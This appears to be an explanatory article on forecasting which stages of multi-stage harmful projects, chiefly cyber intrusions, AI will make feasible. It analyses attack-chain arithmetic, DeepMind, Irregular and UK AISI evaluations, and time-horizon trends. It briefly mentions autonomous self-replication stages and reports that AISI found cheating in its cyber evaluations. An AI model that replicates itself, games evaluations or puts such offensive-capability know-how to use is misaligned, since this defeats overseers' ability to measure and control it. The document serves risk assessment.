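# Forecasting which step of a multi-stage harmful task AI will unlock next

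## Stages, bottlenecks and what a forecast has to predict

Many of the worst harms people fear from AI would take a long series of steps. An intruder who wants a company's data has to get into its network, stay there and find the right machine. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to plan, buy supplies and do laboratory work. AI can make one step easy and leave the next just as hard, so the danger from a model depends heavily on which steps people still can't complete with its help. AI developers, government institutes and forecasters have been trying to identify those steps and predict when AI will make them feasible.

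### The attack chain

An attack chain is the ordered series of stages that a harmful project must pass through to succeed. The idea comes from the military. US targeting doctrine divides an engagement into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the effects, and treats them as a chain "because any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". That explanation comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper that the defence company Lockheed Martin first put out in 2011. It carried the idea over to computer intrusions, with seven stages:

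1. Reconnaissance: choosing a target and learning about it.
2. Weaponisation: preparing the malicious software.
3. Delivery: getting that software to the target.
4. Exploitation: making it run there.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: opening a channel for orders from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the intruder came for, typically stealing data.

Somewhere around delivery and exploitation the intruder first gets inside the network, a moment that defenders call initial access.

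Hutchins and colleagues, writing for defenders, argued that they can stop an intruder by breaking any one of the seven stages, because the intruder has to complete them all. Even an intruder with a previously unknown software flaw fails if the defenders recognise and block the tools used at another stage. The same reasoning applies when AI provides the improvement, which is why Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) adopted the seven stages for Google DeepMind's own tests in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*.

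The broad stages for biological weapons are planning, acquiring materials and equipment, production in a laboratory, and delivery. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Its broad stages are obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model to the new computers, and keeping the copies running.

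### Multiplying the stages

The bottleneck is the stage that most limits the chance of completing the whole chain. A small example gives this an exact meaning. Take four stages, A to D, and suppose that an attacker gets through them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. If the stages are independent, so that success at one carries no information about success at another, the chance of completing all four is the product:

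0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.036

That is about one attempt in 28. The table shows what happens when AI improves one stage or another.

| | A | B | C | D | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| C improves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.065 |
| D improves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| D improves, then C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.324 |

C and D each gain 0.4, but the gain at D multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 5, while the gain at C multiplies it by only 1.8. In general, changing a stage's probability from p to q multiplies the overall probability of success by q/p, so improving a stage can multiply it by at most 1/p. That limit is 10 for D, 2 for C, and so low for A and B that no amount of progress there would matter much.

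Once D reaches 0.5 it ties with C, and any further progress at D makes C the new bottleneck. Progress at C also matters more than it did before. While D stood at 0.1, raising C to 0.9 added about 0.03 to the chance of completing the chain. With D at 0.5, the same improvement adds 0.144. An ability that looked harmless in last year's assessment can therefore become dangerous without changing, because another stage improved. A forecaster who correctly identifies today's bottleneck still has to work out which stage will be the next one.

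Some chains have no single bottleneck. A model that passes each of seven stages 70% of the time will complete the sequence about once in twelve attempts, and it would need to pass each stage about 91% of the time to complete the sequence in half its attempts. General unreliability limits such a model, so looking for one hard stage would be a mistake.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The chance of completing a chain is always the chance of A, times the chance of B given that A succeeded, times the chance of C given that A and B did, and so on. Independence is the further assumption that success at earlier stages doesn't change the chance of success at later ones, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

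One skill can serve several stages. Suppose two stages each stop half of all attackers. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing both is 0.25, but if both require the same skill and half of attackers have it, the chance is 0.5. In the four-stage example, if everyone who can pass D can also pass A, B and C, the chance of completing the chain is 0.1, nearly three times the product. It can't be higher if everyone has to pass D and only a tenth of attackers can. This limit holds whether or not the stages are independent, and it is the best argument for looking for bottlenecks.

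Dependence can also make the whole sequence harder to complete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation and could not recover from simple errors. These faults are not specific to any stage, so a model could pass a separate test of every stage and still fail the full sequence.

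The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls careless multiplication of stage probabilities the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance and arrived at about 2 percent overall. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's estimates gave him a 25 percent chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. A candidate who clears four stages against expectation is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the estimates for the later stages should have been higher. Yudkowsky also argued that people often forget there may be more than one way to reach a stage, so not everything on the list has to happen. They also lean towards middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can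 make anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics will work as an especially bad example, and Kaufman objected. He said his estimates were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that he left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. Kaufman's position seems fairer, because the arithmetic is sound and the errors come from the inputs. Still, anyone who multiplies estimates for the stages of an attack should heed Yudkowsky's warning and make each estimate conditional on success at the earlier stages.

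Alternative routes cause a different kind of error. Hutchins and colleagues noted that intruders usually exploit a flaw in software but may find it simpler to exploit a person. If D succeeds with probability 0.1 and a separate way round it succeeds with probability 0.3, at least one works with probability 0.37, and the chance of completing the example chain rises from 0.036 to 0.13. An alternative route can also use a second AI model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes how two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, could together get past obstacles that stop each of them alone.

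Retries can also shift the bottleneck. A stage with a 0.1 chance of success fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so ten attempts produce at least one success with probability 0.65. An attacker who can attempt D ten times completes the example chain with probability 0.23 instead of 0.036, and the bottleneck shifts to C, even though no model has become better at D. Retries only help if the attempts differ in a way that affects the outcome, so they won't help a model that fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge.

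Retries also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker. Hutchins and colleagues called any repetition by the adversary "a liability". Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 50% chance that the defenders spot it and shut the attacker out for good. The probability of succeeding at D within ten attempts is then only about 0.18, and allowing a hundred would add almost nothing. Monitoring a network can therefore turn a stage from a minor nuisance into a serious barrier, even if the success rate per attempt stays the same. In a wet lab, where people do physical biology, materials and time are more likely to limit retries.

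### Capability, uplift and harm

The claim that AI will "unlock" a stage can mean that a model can complete the stage, that a model helps a person complete it, or that harm follows. People often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Capability, the narrowest of these, is what a model does under stated conditions, with given tools and a given amount of computation. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. A very capable model can give no uplift if its user is already an expert, or is a beginner who cannot carry out its correct advice. A model that cannot finish a stage may still give uplift by supplying the one hint its user was missing.

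Both uplift and bottlenecks depend on who is attempting the task. A beginner may be held back by a lack of specialist knowledge, while an experienced team with the same goal is short of time. Bengio and colleagues recorded an unresolved debate in biology about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly makes the work possible for novices. In cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compared its members' capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Most thresholds concerned either significant help to people with little expertise or attacks that an AI system carries out from start to finish without people. AI could reach these two kinds of threshold in different years and through progress at different stages.

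Harm depends on how many people attempt a project as well as how likely each is to complete it. If N people could attempt it, a fraction a of them do, and each completes it with probability P, the expected number of completed attempts is N × a × P. Uplift raises P, and it may also raise N by letting less skilled people attempt the project, which a forecast of P alone would miss. N and P are of little help in estimating a, which depends on motives, deterrence and what else those people could do with their time.

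Harm is also hard to attribute to AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyber operations, but could not tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. A rise in recorded attacks might come from AI or from better detection, and a year with few attacks does not refute a forecast that models would master some stage by then. To be checkable, a forecast must specify the stage, the actor, the success rate that counts as "unlocked", the conditions and the date.

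### Four kinds of evidence

Component tests examine one stage or skill at a time. Some are sets of questions, while those in cybersecurity are usually capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained security puzzles that the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. Component tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and only they give direct evidence about a single stage. The Frontier Model Forum calls such a test a bottleneck assessment when experts choose the skill because they think it holds the whole project back. This relies on the ceiling described above, since success at other stages hardly matters if the model cannot do an unavoidable one.

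The conclusion then depends on having picked the right stage and on the failure being real. The Frontier Model Forum gives inventing new biological threats as an example of a wrong pick, because a model may fail tests of that and still help in ways that nobody tested. A failure can also be temporary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, improved the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that the same underlying model then gained nearly ten percentage points on a set of cyber tasks. The best new set-up needed only about 13 percent of the token budget (the amount of text a model may process in one attempt) to match the old one at a 25 percent success rate.

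Successful test results can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3 percent of a capture-the-flag contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Published solutions may also have been in a model's training data. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

End-to-end tests require a model, or a person using one, to complete the stages in sequence. Tests of intrusions use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a long series of actions. The great advantage of end-to-end tests is that nobody has to guess the bottleneck beforehand, because the result reflects shared skills, alternative routes and any failure to keep track of the task. Comparing the result with the product of the separate stage scores is also useful. If a model does worse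 on the sequence than the product implies, something between the stages is stopping it. If it does better, the stages are not independent or the model has found another way through.

These tests also have limits. A run that ends at the third stage gives no information about the fourth. Cyber ranges often lack active defenders, the people or systems that detect and respond to an intrusion under way, so an agent can retry with less risk than it would face in a real network. Biology researchers have to use harmless substitutes for legal and safety reasons. The number of runs is also often small, and AISI's default was ten per task for each model. A stage with a true success rate of 0.1 produces ten straight failures about 35 percent of the time, so a patient attacker may be able to get through a stage on which the model scored zero.

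Uplift studies compare people who have AI access with a control group who do not. They come closest to answering the question that matters for misuse, because they measure how much AI adds to what people could do without it, but they are slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues judged that earlier biology studies, which had found small effects or none, suffered from small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that better models had quickly made them out of date. The Frontier Model Forum points out a subtler problem. To run a fair trial, the organisers give everyone a clear goal, a laboratory and the materials. A real attacker might fail to get these, so a trial can measure uplift at the stages it includes and still miss the actual bottleneck.

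Trends are the only one of the four that directly addresses dates. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation group METR keeps up to date, gives figures at 50 and 80 percent, based on more than a hundred software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model around eight times on every task, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

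P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If β were 1, the model would reach 80 percent only on tasks a quarter as long as h, and in a chain of many stages the higher rate is the one that counts.

The hours in a time horizon refer to human labour. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned against reading them as the length of time an AI can work independently. A curve fitted to software tasks also does not measure progress in obtaining materials or handling equipment.

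Even where a trend applies, the date it gives is sensitive to the rate. If a stage takes a skilled person eight hours and models have a horizon of one hour, the horizon must double three times. AISI estimated that the doubling time for its cyber tasks was at most roughly eight months, which would mean a wait of up to two years. METR's author counted a sixfold rise on software tasks over nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months, which would cut the wait to less than eleven months. AISI warned against reading its figures as a forecast.

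## Google DeepMind's 2025 search for bottlenecks in cyberattacks

In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an evidence-based attempt to find the bottlenecks in cyberattacks. They estimated the resources a human attacker needs for each of the seven stages of the attack chain, then tested a model on the skills that the most resource-intensive stages require. Of those skills, the model was best at hiding and worst at exploiting software flaws. Later tests of other models show how quickly such a ranking can go out of date.

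### The cost-collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues objected that although a high score on a security puzzle is evidence about a model, defenders can't use it to decide what to spend money on. They proposed using the cost of an attack to connect test results to those decisions. Serious attacks have usually included a few stages that took experts a long time, so mostly well-funded groups could carry them out. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take months of expert work. If AI did most of that work, the stage would cost far less, and people with less money and skill could afford the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues considered this the primary risk from advanced AI in cybersecurity.

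They compared their method to the way economists measure inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and DeepMind would track the price of a basket of typical attacks as models improve. The arithmetic is simple. If stage i accounts for a share sᵢ of the total cost, and AI saves a fraction aᵢ of the cost of that stage, then

total saving = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s₇a₇

The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, while its chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If one stage takes 36 percent of the budget and AI makes it free, the attacker still has to pay the other 64 percent. But if nobody can get past one stage, the attack can't succeed, however cheap the other stages are. The cost measure therefore suits attackers who could already carry out every stage and want to spend less. It understates how much AI helps someone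 who lacked a skill and couldn't hire anyone who had it.

### Finding the expensive stages

The first of the method's four steps was to choose which types of attack to study. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents, and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They favoured types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Part of the evidence came from the use of Google's own Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. This evidence shows what those groups wanted from AI, but it doesn't prove that the AI helped them.

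The second step was to find the bottlenecks. The researchers drew a first list of candidates from the breach records of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Ten offensive-security experts at Google then estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. For each stage, they gave a range of working days and expenses, assuming that a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI. A second expert reviewed or commented on every case. The researchers valued the experts' time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost.

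| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Weaponisation cost about $207,000 on average, equivalent to five months of the expert's salary. However, the dollar figures are sensitive to individual cases. Actions on objectives averaged $525,000, but only $16,500 when the researchers excluded the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

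The 10 percent rule is also a loose definition of a bottleneck. The 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks, or two to three each, and AI could eliminate one that barely qualifies while leaving about 90 percent of the attack's cost in place. The choice of a median Google expert matters too, because a beginner would face different bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to state such assumptions openly, including the skills and resources an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues did so, and their table is best read as a list of the stages that are expensive for professionals.

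### Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 50 challenges

For the third step, the researchers tested the skills behind these bottlenecks with 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company. They gave the challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line, and let it issue up to 30 commands per challenge. The challenges had never been public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

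It solved 11 of the 50. It got both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The success rates by skill were:

- 40 percent in operational security, which means avoiding discovery and identification
- 30 percent in malware development
- 11 percent in information gathering
- 6 percent in vulnerability exploitation

These percentages fit 6 solved out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to exactly 11 out of 50. One more success in exploitation would have raised its success rate to 12.5 percent and moved it out of last place, so the order of the bottom two skills could easily be chance. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 28 percent for exploitation and from about 20 to 64 percent for operational security. The gap between the best and worst skills is probably real, though the exploitation challenges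 may have been harder.

Most of the model's failures were of two kinds. It made small errors in its commands, such as using options that don't exist, and these errors were especially damaging in long tasks. It also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying slight variations of something that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly written commands. They attributed many of the failures in exploitation to generic strategies.

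They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. They also thought other evaluators focused too much on exploitation and rarely tested evasion (hiding from defenders) or persistence (keeping access once inside). Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a piece for a wider audience, that AI could be particularly effective in these neglected areas.

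That was a fair reading of the scores, but it fits awkwardly with the cost survey. Rodriguez and colleagues linked the model's best skill, hiding, mainly to installation and to command and control. They estimated that those two stages together make up less than a tenth of the cost of a major attack, so on the cost argument, the model was best where it could save an attacker the least.

The fourth step was supposed to combine the two halves into a "cost differential score" for each model. The 2025 paper has a shaded grid of possible savings by attack type and stage, but no numerical score. The test recorded whether the model solved a challenge. Converting a success rate into money also requires knowing how long a person would have taken and how much checking the AI's work needs. The paper therefore supports its argument about a cost collapse with some evidence of where it might begin, but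 not with measured savings.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later gave more detail on the method. Experts estimated the cost of each stage in more than ten major attacks (s in the sum above), and the researchers estimated what proportion of each stage AI could foreseeably automate (a). In the report's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of DeepMind's "key skills" benchmark, but it did not solve any of the 13 in a new version from start to finish.

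If those 12 were the same hard challenges of which Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one, the hardest tier went from almost entirely unsolved to largely solved in about eight months. They may not be the same, because DeepMind says only that the 2025 framework motivated the benchmark, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety tests, lists a version with eight challenges. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hard challenges would stay out of reach for long.

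### The same skills in September 2026

Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, according to its *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*. It has tested a series of OpenAI models on three broad skills. Network attack simulation covers exploring a network and attacking through it. Vulnerability research and exploitation covers finding and using software flaws. Evasion means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools.

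In September 2026 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported average success rates of 100 percent in vulnerability research and exploitation, 100 percent in network attack simulation and 52 percent in evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored 85, 94 and 51 percent. In DeepMind's test, by contrast, exploitation had been the weakest skill and evasion the strongest.

It would be a mistake to read this as a rise from 6 percent to 100. The two test sets come from the same company and both consist of self-contained challenges, but they differ in several ways:

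- DeepMind used 50 challenges, ten of them trivial or easy. Irregular used 22, which it had described as medium and hard when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.
- DeepMind's figures match the share of challenges solved, while Irregular averages success over repeated attempts.
- The skills only partly overlap. Irregular's vulnerability category includes reverse engineering and cryptography, reconnaissance falls under its network category, and it gives no separate score for malware development.
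- Gemini 2.0 Flash was a light model from one company, and GPT-6 Astra is a leading model from another.

Irregular's earlier results provide a better comparison because they all cover the same three skills. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* contains the scores for o3, and OpenAI published those for GPT-5 four months later. The scores for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex come from Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of each model.

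| Model | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Network attack simulation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 35% | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 80% | 79% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 72% | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52% |

At about the time of DeepMind's paper, o3 was also much better at evasion than at exploitation. Two test sets and two companies' models gave the same order, so DeepMind's ranking was probably accurate at the time. By December the order had reversed because the other two skills had overtaken evasion, which stayed near 50 percent.

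The series isn't perfectly consistent either. The tests of o3 and GPT-5 used 36 challenges, about half of them easy, so the later, harder suite may hide some early progress in evasion. GPT-5 also had 50 turns per challenge, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex could make up to 1,000 tool calls. Scores for the same model also differ between reports. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had given that model 91 percent in vulnerability work, 98 in network attacks and 56 in evasion, four to six points above the figures in the later comparison. Differences of that size mean little, but the rise in exploitation is many times larger, and it happened even though the challenges had become harder.

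Irregular's second suite tests models on longer, multi-stage scenarios, in which they must plan an operation, carry it out and recover from mistakes. The two Codex models completed none of them, despite scoring above 70 percent on the separate exploitation and network skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 27 percent, even though their evasion scores were nearly the same, so evasion was not the bottleneck in these scenarios. The Codex models struggled to combine the skills. They lost track of the task over many steps, or failed to adapt when an earlier assumption turned out to be wrong.

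A third suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating.

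### Forecasting from a snapshot

Rodriguez and colleagues did not predict which skill would improve next, and they said the framework would need continual updating. Their ranking would have wrongly pointed to evasion if someone had used it as a forecast by making the natural assumption that AI will first unlock the stages where it already does best.

A low score is better evidence of where progress would matter than of when it will come. If the 2025 scores are treated as rough chances of getting through a stage, the chance could rise sixteenfold for exploitation, which scored 6 percent, but only two and a half times for operational security, which scored 40 percent. DeepMind's test correctly identified exploitation as a bottleneck for that model, but couldn't show how soon AI would overcome it.

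Even with a second snapshot, a forecaster who followed the trend would have missed the December reversal. Between April and August 2025, Irregular's scores rose by 6 points in vulnerability work, 20 in network attacks and none in evasion. Adding the same gains again gives a December forecast of 41 percent for vulnerability work, 69 for network attacks and 51 for evasion. The actual scores were 80, 79 and 49. The forecast is nearly right for evasion and a little low for network attacks, but only about half the actual score for vulnerability work. Vulnerability work therefore had the highest score in December, although the forecast ranked it last. Some of its jump may come from GPT-5.2-Codex being a specialised coding model, or from changes to the tests.

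The reasons for the failures were a better clue to which step would improve next. Mistyped commands and fruitless repetition also spoil ordinary programming work, so developers had a strong commercial reason to fix them. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025), written with Pattern Labs, reported that Claude Opus 4 had become markedly better at changing its approach instead of persisting with one that had failed, a fault DeepMind had recorded only months before. Such faults had badly hurt exploitation and had affected operational security less, so exploitation stood to gain more as they faded.

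This explanation is easier to give in hindsight than it would have been to use at the time. The o3 system card described nearly the opposite fault, a model that mistook small setbacks for serious failures and changed its whole strategy. The explanation also doesn't show why evasion stopped near 50 percent. One possible reason is that evasion gives a model less feedback to learn from. A model can usually see whether an exploit worked, but a monitoring tool may raise an alarm without the intruder knowing. Timing may matter too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that performance dropped when tasks called for quick decisions, and concluded that the model's skills would transfer less well to settings where avoiding detection is critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggested that the model might remove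 some bottlenecks in finding and exploiting flaws, but that weak operational security still limited its real-world use.

The significance of a 52 percent success rate also depends on the skill, because retrying is safe on an attacker's own computer but risky in a defended network. An operation that had to avoid detection at three separate points, with an independent 52 percent chance at each, would stay hidden only about 14 percent of the time. If one success were enough, evasion would hardly look like an obstacle, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's challenges at least once. GPT-6 Astra missed two, which must both have been evasion challenges given its perfect scores elsewhere.

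DeepMind's cost survey was poorly suited to spotting this obstacle. The experts estimated the working days and money needed to repeat attacks whose outcomes were already known. Their estimates reflect the risk of getting caught only where attackers spend extra effort on avoiding it, and some of that effort would count as weaponisation. A stage could therefore have a low estimated cost even if most attempts end there.

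## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2025, AI models could solve many individual security challenges but usually failed to link several stages into a whole intrusion, so linking the stages looked like the bottleneck. AISI measured this ability on a series of simulated networks called cyber ranges. Within a year, the best models went from low scores on the early parts of one range to solving AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

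### The evidence in December 2025

Models were already improving quickly on separate cyber tasks. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models succeeded half the time on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. The success rate in late 2023 was under 9 percent. During 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

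Results on a cyber range were much weaker. AISI had divided the range into nine flags, each of which takes a series of actions to find, and published results for the first three. Models found the easiest one increasingly often, but success rates on the second and third remained low. AISI concluded that models still struggled with realistic challenges that require success at several stages.

This is weaker evidence about linking than it seems, because AISI measured performance on each flag in isolation. Failing at the first flag did not lower a model's score on the second, so the low scores mean that the second and third parts were hard in themselves. If linking had been the only problem, models would have found each flag separately but not all three in a row. But each flag required several actions, so some of the difficulty may still have come from keeping track of a longer task.

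### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two simulated networks, or ranges, to test whole sequences of steps. Each has a planted route for the model to find. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges, and found that scores kept rising as models used more compute per attempt.

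An AI model first completed all of The Last Ones in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three full runs. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average, so its lead over the older model came mainly from the three full runs.

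Small gains in reliability can have this effect on a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to pass each one about 96.3 percent of the time to finish 30 percent of its attempts. At 98.4 percent per step, it would finish 60 percent. The real steps probably weren't equally hard. If they were equally hard and independent, a model that averages 16 steps before its first failure should finish about one attempt in five and have less than a one in ten chance of failing all ten attempts. Opus 4.6 failed all ten, which is weak evidence that one or more particular steps limited it, in addition to general unreliability.

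Multiplying Mythos Preview's success rate on separate challenges would have badly underestimated its range result. AISI found that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. A model that passed each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones at that rate would finish about one attempt in 24,000. Most of the steps must therefore be much easier than an expert challenge.

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the Cooling Tower range and did not finish it. AISI therefore warned against concluding from this result that industrial equipment was the next bottleneck.

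The failure didn't last. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If the two checkpoints had the same true success rate, the newer one would still finish at least three successes ahead about one time in eight. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the newer checkpoint as the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April, so the stronger model already existed about a month before AISI published results for it.

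Results on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from Irregular that counts only fully completed scenarios, show a breakthrough similar to the one on the simulated network The Last Ones. According to Epoch AI, which collected the scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero, while Mythos Preview scored 29 percent and its June successor, Mythos 5, scored 37 percent.

### Time horizons and their revisions

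AISI also tracks models' time horizons on its narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained tasks. Human experts have made timed attempts at more than a third of the tasks, and AISI uses experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. It calculates each model's horizon at the stricter 80 percent success level. At that rate, a model would complete three tasks as long as its horizon in a row only about half the time.

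AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps constant to compare models over time. On the ranges, models could use up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The published horizons are therefore useful for measuring the rate of progress, but they understate the length of the tasks that models can complete.

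AISI's estimates of that rate changed quickly:

- In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50 and the 80 percent success levels. That would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year.
- In February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year.
- By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

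By a rough calculation, progress was much faster than either doubling rate implied. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025. Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months later, completed every task in the suite of eight hours or more on every attempt, under the same cap. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time on these tasks, in which case the starting point should be higher. Even from one hour, though, reaching eight would have taken 14 months at the faster rate.

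The new horizons are hard to estimate precisely because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI has few human timings for those six. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. Perfect scores set a lower limit on a model's horizon, but AISI can't tell from them where the model's success rate would start to fall. With so few long tasks, a few unusually easy ones could also have inflated the estimates.

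The February estimate was fairly stable. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. But this stability shows only that the curve fitted the older models well, and the next model could still depart from it.

Counting these figures as failed forecasts would also be unfair, because AISI said its fitted curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The 4.7-month figure was an internal estimate that AISI described publicly in May, after the models that exceeded that trend had appeared. Before April, the main public figure was a doubling time of eight months, which AISI had presented as an upper bound. A reader who treated it as a best guess would have expected much slower progress than occurred.

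### Zero Energy

In April, AISI wrote that tests without defences, such as its first ranges, would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models, and that it would move to hardened and defended networks. The prediction was correct, and the hardened network followed in December.

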